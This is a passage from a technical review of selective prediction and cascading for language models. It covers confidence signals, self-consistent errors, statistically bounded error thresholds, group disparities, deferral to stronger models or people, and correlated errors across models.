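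The gain seems to come from better ranking rather than better answers, since the three methods usually had similar error rates at full coverage. Luo and colleagues also compared the models on just the questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. On these questions, the RLVR model's stated confidence averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong, while the RLSR model's averaged 0.89 and 0.52.

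Results on medical exam questions were weaker. The aim was to accept only as many answers as would keep accuracy at 75% or more, which RLVR could not do at any threshold. RLSR reached 78.9%, but it accepted answers to only 38 of the 1,273 questions (3.0%), 30 of them right, so a person would still have had to answer the other 97%. RLCR accepted only 18 answers (1.4%) and fell short at 72.2%, with 13 right. It would have met the target if one more of those 18 had been right.

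### Answers that are wrong, confident and consistent

The hardest errors to route are those a model makes confidently and repeats every time. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 more samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer.

Estimates of how common such errors are vary with the definition. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of errors by instruction-tuned models survived ten resamplings. These figures measure the share of errors that are consistent. An operator who accepts answers based on agreement also needs to know the share of consistent answers that are wrong, which is the system's selective risk. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48%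 of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. This figure is rough because the audit pooled runs by students who had not recorded the exact model version. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options, and shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. As a result, checking whether samples agree misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

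Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. With reasoning on, this rose in all ten of his comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller Qwen3 model on competition mathematics. The effect persisted in all nine comparisons that he could restrict to questions both modes got wrong, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because the questions the reasoning mode still gets wrong are ones with a single tempting wrong answer. Reasoning still helped overall, as the share of questions on which the model failed in more than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average.

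Tan and colleagues then tested how well each signal separates right answers from the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Re-checking by the same model | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
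| Trained error predictor | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Predictor that also uses a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy goes from one of the best signals to the worst, largely by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The poor results for token probabilities and re-checking are more worrying because the definition does not require them. The trained predictor holds up best among the signals that use one model, so the model's internal activity must contain some trace of the error that does not appear in its answers. That advantage shrinks on a set of questions the predictor was not trained on, where its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79.

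A stricter threshold can reduce the error rate only so far. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the error rate among these zero-entropy answers is the lowest that the signal can achieve. With another model, Ministral 8B, the system could not use entropy signals to bring the error rate on biomedical questions below 15% without rejecting nearly everything. Adding a trained predictor lowered this limit.

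A second model can help detect errors because different models tend to make different ones. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The second model only has to read the first model's answer, and a predictor then uses the internal activity of both. The second model can be small. Adding one with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on one dataset from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879.

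Some earlier systems consulted other models only when the first model's uncertainty was high, so they missed errors it made with low uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the answers on which the first model was least uncertain. Other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones, so checking other models' answers is useful even when the first model's uncertainty is low.

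### What limits any signal

Rabanser and Papernot measure a signal against a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a share *a* of all answers is right, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to coverage *a*. Beyond that, the accepted answers include wrong ones, and accuracy at coverage *c* is *a*/*c*. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers and 100 errors, a perfect ranking would leave no errors at 80% coverage. The actual signal left 30 errors among the 800 accepted answers, so the gap in accuracy was 3.75 percentage points.

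They show that five quantities together set an upper limit on this gap. One is noise in the task itself, such as a digit so smudged that nobody could be sure of it. Another is the model's limited ability. A third is ranking error, defined as

E[*η* | best possible selection] − E[*η* | actual selection]

where *η* is an answer's true chance of being right and both selections contain the same number of answers. The other two are chance variation in a finite test set, and practical faults such as incomplete training or a change in the kind of input.

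A better signal directly reduces only the ranking error. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers, rescaling the scores improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most because it changed the order of the scores. The gap widened when they corrupted the images or used medical scans from a different hospital. Their main experiments used images and artificial data, and they ran only a preliminary test on language models. The five quantities also overlap, so an operator cannot divide a measured gap exactly among them.

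Althoubi works out one such limit for language models, which comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is *a* and the chance of a lucky guess is *c*, the share of questions to which it knows the answer is

*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of difficult four-option science questions right, which makes *K* about 18%. About 53% of its right answers were therefore lucky guesses. An ideal signal would rank every answer the model knew above all the wrong ones, but it would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. The best possible AUROC is then 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Agreement among samples reached 0.605, which looks less poor against this limit than against a perfect score of 1.

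Combining signals can reduce the ranking error if their errors differ. Phillips and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between semantic entropy and their trained predictor, and combining the two usually improved the ranking. Althoubi's combination of six signals had a slightly higher AUROC than agreement alone when the test included the questions used to fit it, but no advantage on the four other datasets. Fitting probably favors the signals that work for a particular kind of question, and the resulting combination does not carry over to other kinds.

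When Althoubi fitted a combined score to one family of models and used it on another, it usually still ranked answers fairly well, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same likelihood of error. In the worst case, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted to the right family. An operator who switches models may be able to keep the same signal, but will need to choose the threshold again.

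## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

A routing signal only ranks answers, so the operator has to decide how far down the ranking to accept them. If the operator knows what errors and reviews cost, a short calculation gives the threshold. Otherwise, the operator can set a maximum error rate for accepted answers and use a labelled sample to find a threshold that meets it.

### What errors and reviews cost

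Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and the reviewer never makes a mistake. Accepting an answer that has probability *p* of being wrong costs $100 × *p* on average, while reviewing it always costs $5. The two are equal at *p* = 5%, so the operator should review any answer more likely than that to be wrong. With an error cost of *L* and a review cost of *C*, review pays when

*p* > *C* / *L*

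This is the simplest form of Chow's rule. It assumes a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers miss errors. If the reviewer corrects a share *k* of them, the expected cost of a review is *C* + (1 − *k*)*pL*, which is less than *pL* when

*p* > *C* / (*kL*)

For a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors, the cut-off rises from 5% to 5/80, or 6.25%. If the reviewer also changes a share *h* of right answers to wrong ones, the cut-off becomes (*C*/*L* + *h*) / (*k* + *h*). The reviewer in the earlier example did this to about 1.5% of right answers, which would raise the cut-off to about 8%.

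In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for systems that read invoices and bank statements. The rule assumes that a fixed share *r* of items is wrong after review, however many were wrong before, so review is worthwhile when *p* > *r* + *C*/*L*. This assumption fits a reviewer who retypes each figure from the page without looking at the machine's reading, but the 80% model better fits one who checks that reading for mistakes.

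Under either model, the threshold depends on the stakes. If a review costs $5 and corrects 80% of errors, it is justified for a potential $1,000 error when the chance of error exceeds 0.625%, but never for a $6 one. An invoice's total and its free-text description should therefore have different thresholds. The operator must be able to adjust them, which is hard when a model has been trained to decide for itself when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports that retraining one such model with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage.

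Chow's rule requires a probability of error, so calibration matters here, although it doesn't for ranking. An operator with only a ranking can label a sample and set the threshold where about 6.25% of nearby answers are wrong. The error rate among all accepted answers will be lower, because most of them score well above the threshold. Lowering the threshold until 6.25% of *all* accepted answers are wrong would let through many answers that are worth reviewing.

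It is often hard to quantify how bad an error or an abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, which can make a mistake or hand control back to the driver unnecessarily. Instead of estimating how bad each outcome is, the user of their method specifies a maximum error rate.

### How many cases a bound needs

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold, labels *n* accepted answers and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of cases needed to rule out an error rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence:

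*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted answers is below 1% takes 299 labeled answers if none are wrong, 473 if one is wrong, and 628 if two are. For a 0.1% limit, it takes about 2,995 with no errors. Only accepted answers count, so at 80% coverage the operator would have to label about 374 answers to get 299 accepted ones.

When the sample contains errors, the 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain that few errors or fewer only 5% of the time. In the earlier example, 30 of the 800 accepted answers were wrong, so the measured error rate is 3.75%, but the upper bound is just over 5%.

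These figures hold only if the operator chose the threshold before seeing the labels. Suppose an operator tries 20 thresholds whose true error rates are all slightly too high, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the trials were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Trials on the same sample overlap, so the actual figure is lower, but the chosen threshold's measured error rate will still tend to be lower than its true error rate. Researchers therefore choose the threshold on one sample and measure its error rate on another.

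### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv also correct the bound for the number of thresholds tried. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, works as follows:

1. Label *m* answers to questions that the model did not see in training, and sort them by score.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the ranking, count the errors above it and compute the upper bound on the error rate.
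3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat for log₂ *m* rounds, halving the remaining range each time.

The user also sets *δ*, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and the procedure divides it equally among the rounds. With 5,000 answers there are 13 rounds, so a *δ* of 0.1% gives each round less than 0.008%.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5% of the images wrong. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. It met all six targets they tried. For five of them, the error rate was slightly higher on the test images than on the images used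 to choose the threshold.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this kind of bound to language models that act as judges. Each judge compares two responses to the same request and predicts which one most people would prefer. The cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, goes first. When a judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the case passes to the next judge, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold, the system gives no judgment.

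The method estimates confidence by showing the judge five past choices by one human annotator and asking what that annotator would prefer. It repeats this with five sets of examples and averages the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

The threshold search starts near a confidence of 1 and moves down until the upper bound on disagreement exceeds the target. Because the order is fixed in advance, the search can test each threshold at the full *δ*. It fails only if it accepts the first threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds the target, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. With three judges, each gets a third of *δ*, and the procedure calibrates each later judge only on cases that the earlier judges left undecided.

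Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using 500 human-labelled cases, allowed a 10% chance of failure and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with a target of 90% agreement with people, and for chatbot conversations (Chatbot Arena), with a target of 85%.

| Method | Coverage, TL;DR | Runs that met 90% | Coverage, Chatbot Arena | Runs that met 85% |
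|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the threshold that met the target on the sample worked only about half the time, because the true rate is roughly as likely to be worse than the measured one as better. Using the upper bound fixed this with little or no loss of coverage. A strict target still leaves a lot of work to people, who would have to judge the remaining 44.3% of the summaries. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80% that GPT-4 alone narrowly misses, coverage rose to 79.1%, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those judgements.

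The cascade doesn't always save money. Asking each judge five times cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per case. Asking each judge once cost about a third less than GPT-4 and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Several papers build on this design. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a learned confidence score and reports higher success rates on four datasets. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) raises coverage by sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and its observed error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested. Earlier guarantees for model judges covered only choices between two responses, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends them to larger sets of options.

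### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that uses a simpler calculation and gives a weaker kind of guarantee. It applies to any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Escaped errors as a share of *all* outputs meet this condition, because raising the threshold can remove escaped errors but never add any.

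Suppose the operator labels 500 outputs and wants escaped errors to be at most 5% of all outputs. The method assumes the worst about the next output, counting it as one more escaped error, and picks the lowest threshold at which

(escaped errors in the sample + 1) / 501 ≤ 0.05

The threshold can allow up to 24 escaped errors in the sample of 500 outputs. Adding the next output makes 501, and it is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being an escaped error is at most 5%.

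That chance is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, as well as over the next output, so a particular sample can give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit a medical imaging system to missing 10% of tumour pixels. Across 1,000 random splits, the system missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The method of Jung and colleagues instead limits how often a sample gives a threshold that misses the target.

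Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can also rise as the threshold rises. If 1 of 10 accepted answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes four right ones, the rate rises from 10% to about 17%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount when losses can increase with the threshold. They suggest replacing each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the method very cautious.

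Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a less cautious repair. If the operator picks the lowest threshold that meets a target *α* (below 50%) on *n* labelled cases, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is at most

*α* + 2(1 − *α*) E[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

where *K* is the furthest the threshold moves in the ranking when one labelled case is left out. With a target of 10%, 1,000 cases and an average *K* of 5, the limit is about 10.9%. A good ranking keeps *K* small, but the operator has to estimate it from the same data.

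### When the assumptions fail

Under the guarantee from Geifman and El-Yaniv, or from Jung and colleagues, the error rate among accepted answers from the same population is at most *α*, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the labelled sample. With *δ* at 10%, up to one calibration in ten may produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds *α*, and the sample alone would not be enough to identify which. The limit applies to the long-run average, so a particular batch can contain more errors. It does not cover answers routed to the reviewer or the reviewer's mistakes.

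The mathematics also assumes that the labelled cases are independent. This often fails for AI agents, because developers run them many times on the same tasks, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. The information in *n* attempts is then worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, had 512 attempts at 32 web tasks with a correlation of 0.80, which made them worth about 39. The standard bound allowed a model to judge 98% of the attempts with at most 20% errors and a 5% chance of failure. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the resamples.

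They instead compute the bound by resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the resulting threshold exceeded the error limit in at most 1% of trials. This method is approximate. They also tried stricter methods with exact guarantees for grouped data, but these could not certify any threshold on their datasets. The standard bound failed on only one real dataset, and they could not make it fail in simulations.

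With the new bound and a 10% error limit, a small trained judge could settle 30% of attempts at tool-use tasks and 59% of attempts on live websites without human review, but it did so by marking attempts as failures. Gan and colleagues could rarely certify the judge to mark attempts as successes, which an operator would need to accept an agent's work unchecked.

The labels may be wrong too. If the labeller notices only 80% of errors, 299 cases with no recorded errors support an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, rather than 1%. Jung and colleagues treat the annotators' majority answer as correct, so their guarantee is about agreement with people and does not cover mistakes that most people share. An average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on cases the judges accepted, compared with 82% on cases the judges declined.

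The correction for trying several thresholds covers only the thresholds that the procedure itself tries. An operator who repeats the procedure with several signals or prompts and keeps the best result has to correct for those attempts too. Setting separate limits on different kinds of error also requires a correction. To be 95% confident of ten limits at once, an operator can allow each a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the number of error-free cases required for each limit from 299 to 528. Lonkar adds that if no threshold meets the limits, the operator should not relax them after seeing the test results.

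Changes in the inputs can break the guarantee even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model gets 1% of accepted typed receipts and 10% of accepted handwritten ones wrong. If 5% of the accepted receipts are handwritten when the operator sets the threshold, the error rate is 1.45%. If the handwritten share grows to 40%, the error rate rises to 4.6%, and a certified limit of 2% no longer holds.

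Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this by setting thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and applying them to responses from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment. The conversations came from the same website, though, so only the chatbots changed. Larger changes are riskier, as Rabanser and Papernot found with scans from a different hospital.

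If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the operator knows how, they can correct the estimate by giving more weight to labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common. If the model has become less accurate on a given kind of input, or its scores have changed meaning, the operator needs new labels. Regular audit samples can show when new labels are needed.

### Groups with more errors

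A model can also meet an overall error limit and still have a high error rate in one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

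Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on every dataset, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or even fell. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

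To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a threshold, 84% of the answers are right, and with a threshold of 1, about 96% of the accepted ones are. In another group, the curve has the same standard deviation but is centred on −0.5, so only 31% of the answers are right. The same threshold removes 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers falls to 18%.

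"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions (the margin is the model's confidence, made negative when its answer is wrong), a group's accuracy on answered questions rises with the confidence threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind other groups. On all five datasets tested, the worst group did worse than it would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread at random across the groups.

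The proposed fix is to train the model to minimise its loss on whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy much more similar across groups, and a stricter threshold then raised the worst group's accuracy at close to the rate of the random comparison. The method requires group labels for the training examples, which developers often lack. The experiments used classifiers that predate today's language models, but the explanation should apply to any model whose confident errors are concentrated in one group.

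An operator who cannot retrain the model can set a separate threshold and limit for each group if they can identify the groups when answers arrive. Each group needs its own labelled sample. If a group makes up 2% of accepted answers, the operator would have to randomly sample about 14,950 of those answers to find 299 from the group, and a single error among the 299 would be too many to support a 1% limit.

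## Sending doubtful outputs to a stronger model

Answers that fall below the threshold need to be checked. Many systems send them to a stronger model first, because it usually costs less than a person and responds sooner.

In a cascade, a cheaper model answers every question and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive model, which usually answers them from scratch. FrugalGPT, a 2023 proposal for cutting the cost of using language models, was an early example. A router is a different design that picks a model based on the question alone, before any model has answered.

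Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per question, the large one costs 10 cents, and 20% of questions need the large one. The cascade costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents per question, because the small model always runs. The router costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 cents. It is slightly cheaper but, like any method that checks only the input, it misses errors in the small model's answers. Self-REF's confidence tokens can flag those errors.

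### When a second model helps

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold, and the first model had 130 of those right. If a second model's answers replace them, then

change in right answers = errors fixed − right answers spoiled

If a second model corrects 30 of the 70 errors among the 200 routed cases but gets 40 of the 130 right answers wrong, it gets 120 right, and the system's total falls from 900 right answers to 890. This could happen even with a second model that has 92% accuracy over all 1,000 questions, if all 80 of its errors fell among the routed cases. To help, the second model must get more than 65% of the routed cases right, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it will.

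A stricter threshold sends more answers to the stronger model, but the first model is more likely to have these extra answers right, so routing them is less likely to help. The operator can find where routing stops helping by running both models on a labelled sample of routed cases and counting how many wrong answers the stronger model corrects and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones.

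### A pre-registered test on clinical trials

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested a cascade in which the larger model often did worse. Li trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to read an article about a randomised trial and classify whether the treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. The second model was Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter general-purpose model with no training on this task. The test had 1,218 questions about 333 articles.

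Li registered four criteria for success before the small model made any test predictions, and the model met them all. Its expected calibration error was 0.017, against a limit of 0.05. Its probabilities were more accurate than Gemma's and than those of a baseline that always gave the usual frequency of each result. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three possible results equal weight, was 0.925 against Gemma's 0.867. Li registered the selective prediction and deferral analyses as secondary, so their results are estimates and not confirmatory tests.

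Selective prediction worked well. The small model got 7.3% of all the questions wrong, but among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, only 2.6% were wrong (25 of 975). The most confident 35% contained no errors. Sending the remaining answers to Gemma was less successful.

| Share sent to Gemma | Questions sent | Accuracy, least confident sent | Change in right answers | Accuracy, random questions sent |
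|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.7% | 0 | 92.7% |
| 10% | 121 | 93.4% | +8 | 92.2% |
| 20% | 243 | 91.7% | −12 | 91.7% |
| 30% | 365 | 89.7% | −37 | 91.1% |
| 50% | 609 | 87.7% | −61 | 90.1% |

On the 243 questions where the small model was least confident, it got 179 right and Gemma got 167 right. Switching to Gemma gained eight correct answers on the first 121 questions but lost more than that on the next 122. Li gives no margin of error for these changes, so the gain could be due to chance.

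In another comparison, sending even the least confident 10% of questions to Gemma lowered accuracy. Li had trained one version of the small model on all 2,657 training articles, whereas the released version used only the 1,431 with permissive licences. The version trained on all the articles had an accuracy of 94.09% on its own and 92.94% when Gemma answered that 10%, a loss of about 14 right answers. Sending more questions to Gemma did not help either, so Li decided before training the released model that it would not defer at all.

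Gemma was right on only 37 of the released model's 89 errors, and wrong on 100 questions that the released model had right. Even a perfect rule for choosing which answers to send could have raised accuracy only to 95.7%. A rule trained to make this choice did no better than sending the least confident answers. When 30% or 50% of answers were sent, sending the least confident ones did worse than sending random ones, probably because the same questions were difficult for Gemma and it lacked the small model's training on the task.

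The test does not rule out that a larger model could help, because Gemma had its reasoning switched off, saw no worked examples and used a prompt that Li had not tuned. Reasoning or a few examples might have improved its results, but at a higher cost. Even without them, 1,000 questions cost $2.44 in computing time with Gemma, compared with $0.30 with the small model.

A larger model can also be the worse checker when neither model has special training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on difficult science questions. The majority answer from 50 samples was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. A cascade that sent mini's low-confidence questions to GPT-4.1 did worse than mini alone. But cascades can work when the second model is clearly better on the cases it receives. *C3PO* (Valkanas et al., 2025) reports that its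 method, which needs no labelled answers, beat earlier cascades in both accuracy and cost on mathematics and reasoning tests.

### Chains of two models and a person

Some systems put a person after the second model. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, use two scores for each answer. Confidence is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and uncertainty is the margin of error on that estimate. The escalation rule is:

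1. The small model answers. If its uncertainty is too high, the question goes straight to a person.
2. Otherwise, the answer stands if its confidence is above the threshold.
3. If its confidence is too low, the large model answers the question again. That answer stands unless its own uncertainty is too high, in which case a person decides.

The system adjusts its thresholds to minimise

P(escaped error) + *λ*c × average computing cost + *λ*a × P(question goes to a person)

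where the two *λ*s set how much computing and human work matter compared with errors. In their experiments *λ*a was 0.1, so ten questions sent to a person counted as much as one escaped error.

The workshop version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describes tests with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One of the two models checked each of the small model's answers to produce a confidence score. When the large model did the checking, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing on easy school science questions than using the large model for every question. The advantage was 38% on harder science questions and unclear on two sets of medical questions. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade had no clear advantage on any of the four sets. Checking an answer takes the large model much less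 computing than writing one with reasoning, so it is practical for the large model to check every answer and rewrite only some.

The researchers then let the thresholds adjust over 1,000 questions, treating the person's answers as correct. By the formula above, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three of the four sets. The exception was MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions on which the confidence scores were poor.

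Zellinger and Thomson (2025) also measured delay in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, which tested models on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. In their simpler system, "Ask", a reasoning model answers the question, but if its reasoning runs too long, the question goes to a person. When Ask deferred 7.5% of questions, Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest fell from 2.8% to less than 1%, and the lowest rate they report is 0.5%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to 3% as deferral rose towards 20%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, so the length of its reasoning did not help identify which questions to defer in this test.

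"Fail Fast, or Ask" puts a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama answers the question and then estimates the probability that its answer is true. If this probability is high, the system keeps the answer. If it is in the middle, the question goes to the reasoning model. If it is very low, the question goes directly to a person, which saves the time the reasoning model would have spent on it. The table shows the results when Llama handled half the questions without the reasoning model, either by answering them or by passing them to a person. Accuracy is for the questions that no person answered, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%.

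| Reasoning model | Accuracy without Llama | Accuracy with Llama | Change in delay | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 93% | −26% | −36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | −28% | −2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 94% | −13% | −15% |

Losing three percentage points of accuracy roughly quadruples Qwen3's error rate, from 1% to 4%, for a cost saving of only 2%. When Llama handled 75% of questions, delays fell by about half, but accuracy dropped to 85% or 86% for all three systems.

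Delay also fell by only 26%, less than the models' average response times would suggest. DeepSeek R1 takes 89.7 seconds per question on average and Llama takes 12.4, so running Llama on every question and R1 on half of them should take 12.4 + 0.5 × 89.7, or about 57 seconds per question, 36% less than R1 alone. The actual saving was smaller because the questions that reach R1 are harder than average and R1 reasons for longer on them, an effect Zellinger and Thomson call latency drag. They assume in all their figures that the person never makes a mistake and answers instantly, so the true delay would be longer.

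### Mistakes that models share

A second model cannot correct an error it also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

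Recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

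*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model is wrong on about 60% of the judgements the first gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. In 1,000 judgements by the first model, 80 would be wrong, and the second model would agree with about 48 of those. It would disagree with the other 32 and with about 32 right judgements. If the operator sent every disagreement to a person and accepted the rest, the error rate among accepted judgements would fall from 8% to about 5%. With independent errors, it would fall below 1%.

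Adding a third such judge helps less than it seems, because three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for repeated attempts at one task.

Weaker models' errors are more independent of the leading models' errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of five small open models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Based on these averages, a small model would disagree with more than half of a leading model's errors, but also with about a third of its right answers, so a person would have far more to review. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

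Shared errors also distort measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. An operator who uses a second model to estimate how many errors went undetected would therefore tend to get too low a figure, and needs some answers with trusted labels to correct it.

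Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent errors of very accurate models, so the correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high. Models can also agree because they favour the same answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) recommends changing the order of the options before treating shared errors as shared gaps in knowledge. It also reports that agreement with two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than agreement among 100 of its own samples, although this comparison was not planned in advance.

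Choosing a second model from another company is therefore not enough to make its errors independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how similarly 38 models arrange text in their responses to open-ended prompts. Two models' responses compress better together when they share such patterns. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors in this way. Nobody has yet shown that choosing a second model by this method improves a cascade.

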